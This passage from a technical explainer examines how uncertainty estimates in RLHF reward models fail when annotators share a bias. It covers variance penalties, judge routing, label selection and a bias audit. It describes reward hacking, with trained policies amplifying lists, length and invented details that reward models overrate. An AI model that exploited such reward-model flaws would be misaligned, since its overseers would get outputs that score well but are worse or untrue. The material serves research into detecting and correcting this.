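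The benefit depends on how much the variances differ between responses. When Banerjee and colleagues narrowed the range of scores from 1–100 to 1–10, the variances became more alike. The returns of the ordinary policies went from being 4.5 times as variable as those of the variance-aware policies to 1.8 times.

### Dividing the reward by its variance

Dividing the reward by the variance is flawed because the result depends on where zero is on the reward scale. Responses A and B from the earlier example have rewards of 3 and 2.5 and variances of 1 and 0.25, so the division gives 3 for A and 10 for B. Subtracting 3 from both rewards changes the results to 0 and −2, which reverses the order.

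The revised 2024 paper fixes this by centring the rewards first. Its method, Risk-Aware Policy Optimization (RAPO), gives each response the score

S = (r − c) / σ², where c = Σ(r/σ²) / Σ(1/σ²)

The centre c is an average that gives more weight to reliable rewards. Suppose a suspicious response has a reward of 5 and a variance of 9, while two ordinary ones have rewards of 3 and 2 and variances of 0.5. Then c is 2.57 and the scores are 0.27, 0.86 and −1.14, so training mostly reinforces the ordinary response with a reward of 3. If the centre were the plain average, 3.33, that response would fall below it. The interval-based reweighting by Pan and colleagues has this problem because it keeps the plain average.

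In practice, Banerjee and colleagues draw only one response per prompt, so they compute c over a batch of different prompts. This makes the correction cruder, because some prompts have lower rewards than others whatever the response.

The experiments used PPO with 20 heads on a 1-billion-parameter language model. In each run, one head supplied the reward and the other 19 supplied the variance. The table shows how often a separate gold reward model scored the trained policy no higher than the starting one, at a small and a large permitted KL divergence.

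| Reward used in training | Pythia-1.4B, KL up to 0.5 | Pythia-1.4B, KL up to 8 | Qwen2.5-7B, KL up to 0.5 | Qwen2.5-7B, KL up to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward | 15.5% | 37.8% | 27.7% | 64.3% |
| Reward minus 0.1 × variance | 15.7% | 37.2% | 26.7% | 62.3% |
| RAPO | 14.8% | 24.7% | 7.0% | 4.7% |

The gain on Qwen2.5-7B is very large, while the variance penalty made almost no difference. The penalty may have been too weak, since the table covers only one strength. The number of runs is also unclear, because the text gives 20 per setting for Qwen2.5-7B and a table gives 60 to 69. Even a tiny improvement over the starting policy counts as a success, so the percentages don't show which method produced the best answers.

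The size of the ensemble matters too. In a bandit simulation, the risk was 0.8% with exact variances, 2.3% with variances estimated from five members and 5.2% with three. Ignoring the variance gave 3.4%, so using a variance estimated from three members was worse than using none. With five heads on Qwen2.5-7B, RAPO still did much better than plain PPO. But the risk for plain PPO at the small KL limit also rose, from 27.7% with 20 heads to 48.2% with five. Plain PPO doesn't use the variance, so something else must have differed between those runs.

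### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Penalizing uncertainty makes training more cautious but doesn't make the reward more accurate. If a better judge is available, a developer can have it check the uncertain cases. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model that reasons before giving a verdict. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where style can mislead a reward model, DeepSeek-R1 was right 78.9% of the time, compared with 46.6% for a strong ordinary reward model, which is worse than guessing. But a reasoning judge takes many times longer than a reward model, so using it for every comparison would slow down reinforcement learning.

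Their reward model takes both responses together and predicts the gap g between their rewards. This avoids the arbitrary constants that make the variance of a single response's reward hard to interpret. The last layer approximates a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model in which uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. It gives

u = √(1 + λ · φᵀΣφ)

where φ is a vector of features of the pair, Σ is the posterior covariance of the layer's weights and λ is a scaling factor. For a familiar pair, u is close to 1. The model uses g/u as its prediction, so a gap of 2 means an 88% preference when u = 1 and a 73% preference when u = 2.

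Pairs with u above a threshold go to the judge. A pair with a gap near zero and a low u stays with the reward model, because the uncertainty about which response is better probably comes from people disagreeing.

On both RewardBench and RM-Bench, the reward model's accuracy fell as u rose. Sending uncertain pairs to the judge worked better than sending the same number of random pairs, both on these benchmarks and in the quality of the trained language model, because the judge can correct more errors where the reward model is less accurate. Suppose, for example, that the reward model is right 80% of the time overall but only 60% of the time on the most uncertain fifth of pairs, and the judge is right 85% of the time everywhere. Sending a random fifth to the judge raises overall accuracy by 1 point, while sending the most uncertain fifth raises it by 5.

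Xu and colleagues compute a response's advantage as its average gap to the other responses in its group, so the number of pairs grows quickly with group size. A group of four has six pairs, but a group of 16 has 120. Sending a quarter of those 120 pairs to the judge means 30 slow calls for one prompt. A developer can keep the expected number of calls within a fixed budget by setting the threshold from recent values of u.

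The judge's verdict also has to become a number. Xu and colleagues allow three verdicts (one response is better, the other is, or they tie) and treat a win as a high-confidence gap. A pair on which the reward model was too uncertain can then influence training more than a pair with a modest predicted gap, which is reasonable only if the judge is reliable on the uncertain pairs.

### Choosing what to label

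When people do the checking, their answers can also improve the reward model. The most useful pairs to label are those for which plausible reward models make different predictions, because a label will rule some of the models out. One measure of a pair's usefulness is the information gain, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Entropy here measures how unpredictable a choice is, from 0 bits when the outcome is certain to 1 bit for a coin flip.

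Suppose every member of an ensemble predicts a 50% chance that the first response in a pair is preferred. The average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and each member's prediction does too, so the information gain is zero. For another pair, half the members predict 95% and the other half 5%. The average is again 50%, but each member's prediction has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, so the information gain is 0.71 bits.

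*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that this measure has the practical advantage of favouring questions that people can answer confidently. It also warns against unnatural questions, such as asking annotators to compare a terrible response with an irrelevant one, and against making them wait while the program searches for a good pair.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) got its best results from double Thompson sampling, which also takes into account how good the responses might be. It draws a plausible reward function at random, picks the response with the highest reward, and repeats this for the second response. The reward functions come from an epistemic neural network, which takes an extra random input, so each draw acts like one member of an ensemble. If six of ten ensemble members favour response A, three favour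 B and one favours C, annotators will mostly compare A with B. They will rarely see a response that no member ranks first, however uncertain its reward is. This method reached high performance with far fewer labels.

A later system from the same line of work at Google DeepMind collects labels while the language model trains. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) report that with fewer than 20,000 labels it matched ordinary RLHF trained on 200,000. They extrapolate that with a million labels it would match ordinary RLHF trained on a billion.

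A tenfold reduction in labels may correspond to only a modest improvement in quality. If the formula by Aouad and colleagues applied here, going from 20,000 to 200,000 labels would raise the attainable gain by only about 11%. The reduction also comes from several changes together, including updating both models as labels arrive and adding a small positive nudge to each training signal. Fresh labels on the current model's responses would probably help even if the program chose the pairs at random.

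### Weighting safety rules by their entropy

Uncertainty can also guide how a reward model combines several heads. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained one head for each of ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. Llama3-70B-Instruct rated every response in about 70,000 preference pairs under each rule. *ENCORE* then computed the entropy of each rule's ratings across the dataset. This entropy is high when the ratings are spread evenly over the scale.

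Rules with higher entropy were worse at predicting which response people preferred. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one dataset, −0.96 on another and −0.93 on both combined. ENCORE therefore gives each rule a weight proportional to e^(−H/τ), where H is the rule's entropy and τ is 2 by default. A rule with an entropy of 0.5 gets 2.7 times the weight of one with an entropy of 2.5.

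This scored 88.5% on RewardBench's safety questions, compared with 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for a trained gating network. Most of the gain over equal weights came from one of the five tasks, Do Not Answer, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With a different base model, the overall score rose from 77.7% to 83.1%.

The entropy describes a rule's ratings over the whole dataset, not the uncertainty of any particular score. Low entropy doesn't guarantee that a rule is useful. A rule that gives every response the same rating has zero entropy and would get the largest weight, although it can't distinguish between responses. A rule that always gives preferred responses the top rating and rejected ones the bottom rating would have much higher entropy and perfect accuracy. Li and colleagues' proof that high-entropy rules get small weights assumes that such rules don't rate correct responses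 above incorrect ones. The correlation is therefore an empirical finding about ten rules and one rating model, and developers should check it on labelled pairs before relying on it.

### Setting the penalty strength

The formula μ − σ²/(2β) multiplies the variance by 1/(2β), which can be impractically large. With the KL penalty of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used in PPO, the multiplier would be 50. In best-of-n sampling, they found that 0.5 worked best, though many other values also worked. *A Unifying Lens* uses the same β for the KL penalty and the adversary only for simplicity, and allows the two to differ. It is therefore better to treat the multiplier as a separate setting, λ, and choose it by experiment.

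Best-of-n sampling makes this fairly cheap because the language model needs no retraining:

1. Calibrate the variance on held-out ratings, and remove the part that represents disagreement between annotators.
2. Draw, say, 64 responses for each of 200 prompts and record which one wins at several values of λ, including zero.
3. Ask people to rate the winners without telling them which λ chose each one. Different values often pick the same response, so there are fewer responses to rate than it seems.
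4. Repeat with different numbers of responses, and choose the smallest λ for which human ratings don't fall as n grows.

Shuffling the variances between responses to the same prompt provides a useful control. If the shuffled penalty works equally well, the variance isn't adding useful information. The chosen λ is only a starting point for reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning can reach responses that best-of-n sampling would never produce. The developer should tune λ together with the KL penalty and collect new ratings during training.

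For a model trained on comparisons, the standard deviation is a safer penalty than the variance.

### The costs of excess caution

A strong variance penalty favours bland answers. Suppose an original answer has a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and a safe but bland one has a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. Subtracting half the variance gives 4.0 and 3.46, so the original answer still scores higher. Subtracting twice the variance gives 2.5 and 3.32, which puts the bland answer ahead. Taking the minimum over an ensemble can have the same effect, because if a single member scores an original answer too low, that becomes the answer's final score.

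Filtering changes the mix of topics in the training data. If 10% of the pairs concern law and a filter removes half of all pairs and 80% of the legal ones, law makes up 4% of what remains. The language model gets the least training on the topics where the reward model was least sure. Setting a separate threshold for each topic preserves the proportions but keeps less reliable labels.

The variance penalty is most questionable when the variance measures disagreement between people. The divisive and mediocre answers from the first section both had a mean of 3, with variances of 3.2 and 0.4. At β = 0.5, their pessimistic rewards are −0.2 and 2.6, so the optimal policy would favour the mediocre answer by an extra factor of e^(2.8/0.5), or about 270. Yet two of the five annotators gave the divisive answer the top rating, and none gave it to the mediocre one.

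In an ensemble of Gaussian heads, a developer can avoid this by penalising only the variance of the heads' means, not the average variance they predict. But when some annotators consider a response dangerous, a low quantile may be the right score, as in the jailbreak test by Siththaranjan and colleagues, because a minority's objections can matter more than the average.

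## When the training labels are biased

Penalties, filters and label requests all depend on the variance being large when the predicted reward is far off. This condition fails when annotators share a bias, which shifts the predicted mean without changing the variance. The model can then be confident and wrong about a response.

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, describe an example from earlier work on summarisation. Ziegler and colleagues collected 60,000 comparisons between summaries of articles, and the model they trained learned to copy the opening sentences. They attributed this to annotators who, pressed for time, treated copied text as a quick sign of accuracy. If most annotators took the same shortcut, their labels would have agreed, leaving little disagreement for training a variance output.

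### Why the bias ends up in the mean

Write an annotator's rating of a response as

y = q + b + ε

where q is the true quality, b is the bias that all annotators share, and ε is noise with mean zero and variance s². True quality here means the judgement that the developer wants the model to predict, such as what careful annotators would say after checking the facts.

Likelihood training fits the predicted mean μ to the average rating and the predicted variance v to the average squared error. Because the noise averages zero, the average rating is q + b, and the expected squared error splits into two parts:

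E[(y − μ)²] = (q + b − μ)² + s²

At μ = q + b, only s² is left. The best-fitting outputs are therefore

μ = q + b and v = s²

The mean absorbs the whole bias, and the variance contains none of it.

Changing the loss or architecture would not correct the bias. A response with a quality of 5 and a bias of 1.5 gets the same distribution of ratings as a response with a quality of 6.5 and no bias, so no method that uses only the ratings can distinguish the two, however many ratings it has. This is another case of non-identifiability, and resolving it requires information from outside the labels.

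Comparisons have the same problem, because the preference probability depends on q + b for each response. A bias that affects both responses equally, such as an annotator's strictness, cancels out, but a bias towards length doesn't when one response is longer.

### A long answer and a short answer

Suppose annotators rate two answers on a ten-point scale. The long answer has a true quality of 5, but annotators all overrate it by 1.5, with noise that has a standard deviation of 0.5. The short answer has a true quality of 5.5, and its ratings are unbiased, with noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The table shows what a perfectly trained Gaussian head would predict.

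| | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 5 | 5.5 |
| Predicted mean | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Predicted variance | 0.25 | 1 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 6.375 | 5 |

The short answer is better by 0.5, but the model scores the long one 1.0 higher. Subtracting half the variance from each score widens that gap to 1.375, because annotators agree more about the long answer, which they overrate. If the two variances were swapped, the penalty would narrow the gap to 0.625, but the long answer would still score higher.

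Penalizing variance more heavily makes the example worse. With the pessimistic reward μ − σ²/(2β) from *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, the gap is 1 + 0.375/β, which reaches 2.5 at β = 0.25. The paper warns that the penalty is only as informative as the distribution behind it.

The variance does help when annotators differ in their bias. Suppose half of them overrate the long answer by 3 points and the other half don't overrate it. The average bias is still 1.5 and the predicted mean is still 6.5, but the variance rises from 0.25 to 2.5. Subtracting half the variance gives 5.25, only 0.25 above the short answer, and any multiplier above two-thirds would rank the short answer first. So it is useful to recruit annotators with different habits even if their average bias stays the same, because part of the bias then shows up as disagreement, which the variance measures.

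### What ensembles, posteriors and held-out labels miss

If every member of an ensemble learns from the same labels, member k predicts q + b + δ_k, where δ_k is its error from the random seed or the sample of data. The bias b is the same in every member, so it drops out of their variance. Five members might predict 6.3, 6.4, 6.5, 6.6 and 6.7 for the long answer. Even the lowest is well above 5.5, so taking the minimum doesn't fix the ranking. Giving each member a different sample of the labels doesn't help, because every sample contains the bias.

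When the labels are biased, a posterior gets worse as the data grow. Suppose the prior for the long answer's quality is normal with mean 5 and standard deviation 2, and the ratings average 6.5.

| Ratings | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 2.00 | 1.1 to 8.9 |
| 1 | 6.41 | 0.49 | 5.5 to 7.4 |
| 25 | 6.50 | 0.10 | 6.3 to 6.7 |

The interval contains the true quality before there are any data, but excludes it after a single rating. The calculation is correct if we assume that the errors average zero, in which case 25 ratings are strong evidence for 6.5.

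Held-out labels from the same annotators have the same bias, so the model's calibration error on them is zero despite its mistake. Its 90% interval for the long answer is 5.7 to 7.3, and about 90% of new ratings will fall inside it. It also predicts that 81% of annotators will prefer the long answer to the short one, and 81% of them will choose it.

Such a test would even reject a model without the bias. If a developer corrected the long answer's mean to 5, the squared error on held-out ratings would rise from 0.25 to 2.5. The corrected model would look overconfident, and the rescaling rule would multiply its variance for that answer by ten.

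Theoretical guarantees for variance-aware training don't cover shared bias either. Banerjee and colleagues prove that their method is less likely than ordinary training to produce a policy worse than the starting one. The proof assumes that the reward model's error is Gaussian with mean zero for every response, so it doesn't apply when there is a shared bias. The centred score from their revised 2024 paper is 0.8 for the long answer and −0.8 for the short one, a difference of 1.6 in the wrong direction.

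### How well disagreement tracks error without label bias

Even when the labels are treated as the truth, ensemble disagreement can predict error only weakly. Gleave and Irving measured this on summaries of Reddit posts and news articles. Each ensemble member started as a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new random last layer. They then trained all of each member's weights on a different random half of the data.

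They first trained an oracle reward model on the full set of human comparisons so that they would know the correct answer. They then drew new labels from the oracle's probabilities and trained the ensemble on a subset. For each pair, they compared the variance of the members' predictions with the ensemble's error, measured as the KL divergence between its prediction and the oracle's.

The rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its error was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, so variance explained at most about 13% of the variation in error ranks. The ensemble's preference probabilities were still well calibrated. When choosing 4,096 comparisons to label, picking them by variance did no better than picking them at random.

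Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model. They tested only summarisation, with models of at most about 1.3 billion parameters, so the exact numbers may not carry over to current systems. Xu and colleagues later found that a different measure of uncertainty rose as accuracy on RewardBench fell.

The 2022 experiment is also an easy case for the ensemble. The oracle learned from the same human labels, so anything the annotators wrongly agreed on counted as correct. The correlation of 0.36 covers errors caused by limited data and imperfect training, which are the errors that disagreement within the ensemble is supposed to detect.

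### Errors that all ensemble members share

*Helping or Herding?*, a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, tested whether more varied ensemble members would help. The researchers pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed. Each was fine-tuned five times per task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

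The reward models had similar accuracy on ordinary test data. At the largest size, their accuracy on summaries was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time.

Ensembles of five reward models did better when the members had different pretraining seeds. In best-of-n sampling on summaries, the response chosen by such an ensemble beat the starting model's in 90% of cases, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seed and 85.3% for a single reward model. A larger reward model trained on the same preference data judged the responses.

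The researchers repeated the evaluation with PaLM 2, a language model not trained on the preference data, as the judge and found more reward hacking during reinforcement learning. They conclude that a judge trained on the same preferences can overstate the quality of the results, much as held-out labels from the same annotators would.

The paper also identifies five habits that training amplified despite the ensemble:

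- In the helpfulness task, about 8% of responses in the preference data were lists. After training, the share was around 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members.
- Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long, and the longest passage they shared with the original post also doubled.
- Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

Not all of these errors come from the labels. In the helpfulness data, lists were equally common among preferred and rejected responses, so the annotators showed no obvious preference for them. The reward models probably all extrapolated in the same wrong direction once the policy moved away from the training data. In the summarization data, preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, and training amplified that difference into a doubling of length. Disagreement between ensemble members did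 not prevent either kind of error.

### Biases in current reward models

These problems have persisted through several generations of reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models and still found problems with length, flattery and overconfidence. It also found that the models favoured the writing style of particular language models and were sensitive to the order of answers.

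*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes a search for biases that nobody has listed in advance. A language model proposes features that might raise the reward, based on sampled responses and their rewards. Other language models then rewrite responses to produce pairs that differ, as far as possible, only in one proposed feature. A feature counts as a bias if adding it raises the average reward but a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with the feature less than half the time. The search keeps the most promising features, proposes variations of them and tests those.

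On Skywork-V2-8B, which then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, the search produced 17 candidates across 20 topics. Ten of them held up on new prompts for both the reward model and the judge. One odd finding was that the reward model often gave higher scores to text with extra spaces between the words.

More worryingly, adding specific invented details to answers about events that never happened raised the reward by 2.52 on average, while the judge preferred the invented version only 16% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 2.52 corresponds to a predicted preference of about 93% for that version.

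These tests don't show where a bias came from. Annotators are unlikely to have preferred triple spacing, so that bias looks like the model's own error. The preference for invented details could well come from the labels, since an annotator who doesn't check a quotation may find it convincing. Skywork-V2-8B outputs a single score, so the tests don't show whether a predicted variance would have been large in these cases. The reference is an AI judge, which may have its own biases.

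### Process reward models with labels from a stronger solver

In mathematics, a developer can measure a systematic error directly, because sampling gives the true probability of reaching a correct answer. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, studied process reward models whose labels come from a different language model than the one in use. They split the error as

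r − q_use = (r − q_label) + (q_label − q_use)

Here r is the predicted probability of success, q_label is the true probability for the model that generated the labels, and q_use is the true probability for the model that will finish the solution. The difference q_label − q_use corresponds to the shared bias b. If the labelling model succeeds from some step 80% of the time and the model in use only 50%, a perfectly trained reward model's prediction is still 0.3 too high. Sampling more continuations from the labelling model won't reduce this error.

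Qiao and colleagues' reward model used InternVL3-8B, which handles both text and images. When the test labels came from the same source as the training labels, its errors centred on zero for familiar problems and were much larger for an unfamiliar set of geometry problems. They then measured success for a weaker model with 2 billion parameters, using 16 continuations per step. The reward model overestimated this success on familiar problems, and overestimated it more on MathVision, an unfamiliar benchmark. Part of the extra overestimate on MathVision may be ordinary prediction error, since the reward model is also less accurate on unfamiliar problems.

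They then compared several reward models on success rates measured with InternVL3-8B. BetaPRM predicts a Beta distribution over the success probability, so it also outputs an uncertainty. BayesianPRM, their own method, uses an ensemble. It gives more weight to members it expects to be reliable for the problem at hand, then multiplies each weight by e^(−r/β) to favour members with low predictions. The averages below cover four benchmarks.

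| Process reward model | ECE on MathVision | Average ECE | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, one output | 0.321 | 0.257 | 0.209 |
| BetaPRM | 0.378 | 0.286 | 0.225 |
| BayesianPRM | 0.210 | 0.186 | 0.173 |

Adding an uncertainty output didn't make BetaPRM's predicted probabilities more accurate. The accuracy measures use only each model's single best prediction, though, so BetaPRM's distributions could still have been wider where its predictions were wrong.

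BayesianPRM does better partly because Qiao and colleagues knew the direction of the error and built a downward correction into the method. The correction is limited because a weighted average of the members' predictions never falls below the lowest prediction. If the members predict 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 and the truth is 0.50, the result is at least 0.70. The same correction would also do little for the long and short answers, where one response is overrated relative to the other.

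### How optimisation finds overrated responses

A penalised reward has the form

q + b − λ × (label noise + the model's ignorance)

Among responses of equal true quality, this is highest when the bias is large, annotators agree and the training data contain many similar responses. Optimising against it therefore favours responses that all the annotators overrate.

At η = 0.5, the wrong gap of 1.0 favours the long answer by a factor of 7.4, and subtracting half the variance raises the factor to 15.6. If the reward were the true quality, the factor would be 0.37.

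A language model can also produce more of whatever the bias favours. Suppose every 100 words of padding lower the true quality by 0.2, but annotators overrate each 100 words by 0.5. The score rises by 0.3, so training encourages more padding until the KL penalty outweighs the gain.

The penalty still reduces other errors. Suppose ignorance and bias each contribute an error variance of 1, and the penalty cuts the part from ignorance to 0.1. The total falls from 2 to 1.1, but bias makes up 91% of the remaining error, and the reward model's predicted variance doesn't include it. A low average predicted variance late in training is therefore poor evidence that the rewards are right.

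Much of the evidence for uncertainty penalties comes from simulations that can't reveal this problem. In the experiments by Coste and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues, the gold model that supplied the training labels also judged the result, so the only labels that were wrong by its standard were the ones Coste and colleagues reversed at random.

### Labels from an independent source

The most direct remedy is to have someone else judge a sample of responses. If the training annotators have a bias b₁ and the new source has a bias b₂, the average difference between their ratings is

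b₁ − b₂

If the training labels overrate length by b₁ = 1.5 and the second source is unbiased, the difference between them is 1.5. If the second source also overrates length, by b₂ = 1.2, the difference is only 0.3, and the training labels look almost unbiased. A second group of annotators with the same instructions and time limit is therefore a weak check. Experts who can look things up are better, and answers that a program can verify are better still. AI judges and anchor labels from another model help only where their biases differ from the annotators'.

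A developer who has an estimate of the bias can use it to correct the Gaussian output. Suppose independent ratings suggest that answers like the long one are overrated by 1.5, with a standard error of 0.4. The long answer's corrected mean is 5. Its label noise variance is still 0.25, and uncertainty about the correction adds 0.4², or 0.16, for a total variance of 0.41. Subtracting half of this variance from the mean gives 4.80, so the short answer now ranks first with 5.0. If the errors of single responses have a standard deviation of 1, only about six responses are needed for a standard error of 0.4, and 100 reduce it to 0.1. But the estimate is for the whole class of answers, and individual answers may be overrated by more or less.

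*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) uses a reward model as its own adversary and reports that this can expose and fix the model's blind spots without large-scale relabelling. That is plausible for errors where the model departs from a pattern in its training labels. It can't work for a bias that runs through all the labels unless the method brings in outside information, because the labels alone can't be used to tell such a bias from a real preference.

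The choice of reference also limits *RewardExplainer* (2026), which looks for biases in a sample of 50 response pairs. It keeps a suspected bias only if the reward model disagrees with the human preference and edits in both directions change the score as expected. The first condition filters out many false alarms. But when annotators share the model's bias, their preferences agree with its scores, so the method discards the pairs that a developer with biased labels needs to see.

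### Pairs that differ in one feature

Longer answers often contain more information, so a correlation between length and reward is weak evidence of bias. Pairs of responses that differ only in the suspected feature are more informative. A developer can pad a response without adding content, or remove the padding from a long one, and measure how much the reward changes.

Rewriting a response to change one feature usually changes others too, so Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy asked the rewriting models for minimal edits. They also used models from three companies, since a result that holds for all three is less likely to come from the way one model rewrites. They found that a feature can matter for some prompts and not for others. For example, Skywork-V2-8B strongly preferred lists when the user asked for a how-to guide, but not across a broad mixture of prompts.

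A developer who knows the feature can correct for it after training. *BiasReducer* (2026) adjusts the weights of a linear reward head to reduce its reliance on named attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) targets five style features, including character and paragraph counts. Fein and colleagues report that a simple correction reduced some biases without degrading the rewards, but did little to reduce others.

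Correcting for length bias requires deciding how much of the effect of length is a mistake. If annotators add 0.3 points per 100 words and 0.1 of that reflects useful content, removing the whole effect would underrate long answers. The labels contain only the total, so the split has to come from independent judgements.

### More varied pretraining

*Helping or Herding?* found that ensembles improved when their members had different pretraining seeds, and it released 15 pretrained models so that others could test this. Pretraining several language models is expensive, and it mainly reduces errors that depend on the starting model. With enough biased labels, every sufficiently flexible network converges to q + b, whatever its seed.

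All five T5 models also learned from samples of the same web text. Using base models from different developers might add variety. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) gives a reason to try this, since biases that differ between base models may show up as disagreement, though biases they all share would remain hidden.

### Modelling differences between annotators

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let annotators differ in how reliably they choose the better response. An annotator with characteristics x, such as age or education, prefers A to B with probability

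sigmoid(σ(x) · (r_A − r_B))

The scale σ(x) measures how reliable the annotator is. With a reward gap of 1, an annotator with σ = 2 picks the better response 88% of the time, and one with σ = 0.2 does so only 55% of the time. An annotator with a negative σ tends to pick the worse response. Training alternates between updating the reward and the scale.

Liu and colleagues derive confidence intervals for the reward that shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. They modify best-of-N sampling to choose the response with the highest lower bound. In simulations with 200 and 400 comparisons, their 95% intervals for the model's parameters covered the true values 95.8% and 94.8% of the time. The simulated choices followed the formula the method assumes.

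This helps with careless or contrary annotators, but the formula has no term for a bias that all annotators share. If they all respond to the true reward r plus a shared bias b, the model can usually fit r + b as the reward, and its intervals will narrow around the wrong value.

The method could also penalise annotators who are right. Suppose 80% of annotators favour longer answers and 20% judge only quality. When the longer answer is worse, the minority chooses the shorter one, which has the lower estimated reward. If the annotators' characteristics identify this group, the method may give it a low or even negative scale. A developer who finds such a group should read some of its choices before giving them less weight.

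### An audit for shared bias

The following audit checks a reward model for shared bias. It needs a few hundred prompts, some annotators like those who labelled the training data, and a smaller group of independent judges.

1. List the suspected features before looking at any results. Length, flattery, confident tone and invented detail are good candidates, and an automated search can suggest others.
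2. For each feature, make 200 pairs that differ only in that feature. Add it to some responses and remove it from others, use more than one rewriting model, and have a person check that the content is otherwise the same.
3. Score every pair with the reward model. Record the gap between the means, the predicted variances and any disagreement between ensemble members.
4. Ask the usual annotators to choose between the two versions under the original instructions and time limits.
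5. Ask the independent judges to choose too, with enough time and the means to check facts. Don't tell them which feature is under test.
6. Add some control pairs in which one version contains a planted factual error. If the independent judges miss the errors, they aren't careful enough to serve as the reference.

With 200 pairs, a preference rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a true rate of 60% will usually be distinguishable from 50%. Testing many features requires a stricter threshold, because a few will look significant by chance.

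The three sets of judgements show where an error comes from.

| Reward model | Usual annotators | Independent judges | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the feature | Prefer it | Reject it | The labels share a bias, and more of them won't help |
| Prefers the feature | Reject it | Reject it | The model has made its own error, and more of the usual labels on such pairs should help |
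| Prefers the feature | Prefer it | Prefer it | The feature is a real improvement, or both groups share the bias |
| Is indifferent | Prefer it | Reject it | The labels are biased, but the model hasn't learned the bias |

AUROC (where 0.5 is guessing) can test whether the recorded variances help detect these errors, by measuring whether variance is higher on pairs where the reward model's ranking differs from the independent judges' than on the other pairs. It's worth calculating this separately for the model's own errors and for those it learned from biased labels. Ensemble disagreement may well detect the model's own errors. For errors learned from biased labels, the AUROC should be close to 0.5, or below it if annotators agree most about the responses they overrate. A result clearly above 0.5 would suggest that annotators differ in how strongly they hold the bias, in which case an uncertainty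 penalty may help.

As a final test, the developer can optimise against the model by repeating the best-of-n experiment for setting the penalty strength, with and without the penalty, but with the independent judges rating the winners. For each n, the developer also records how often the suspected feature appears. If the feature becomes more common and the ratings fall only without the penalty, the variance penalty is working. If the ratings also fall with the penalty while the winners' variance stays low, a stronger penalty is unlikely to help. The developer then has to correct the mean with independent labels, or stop optimising when the ratings begin to fall.
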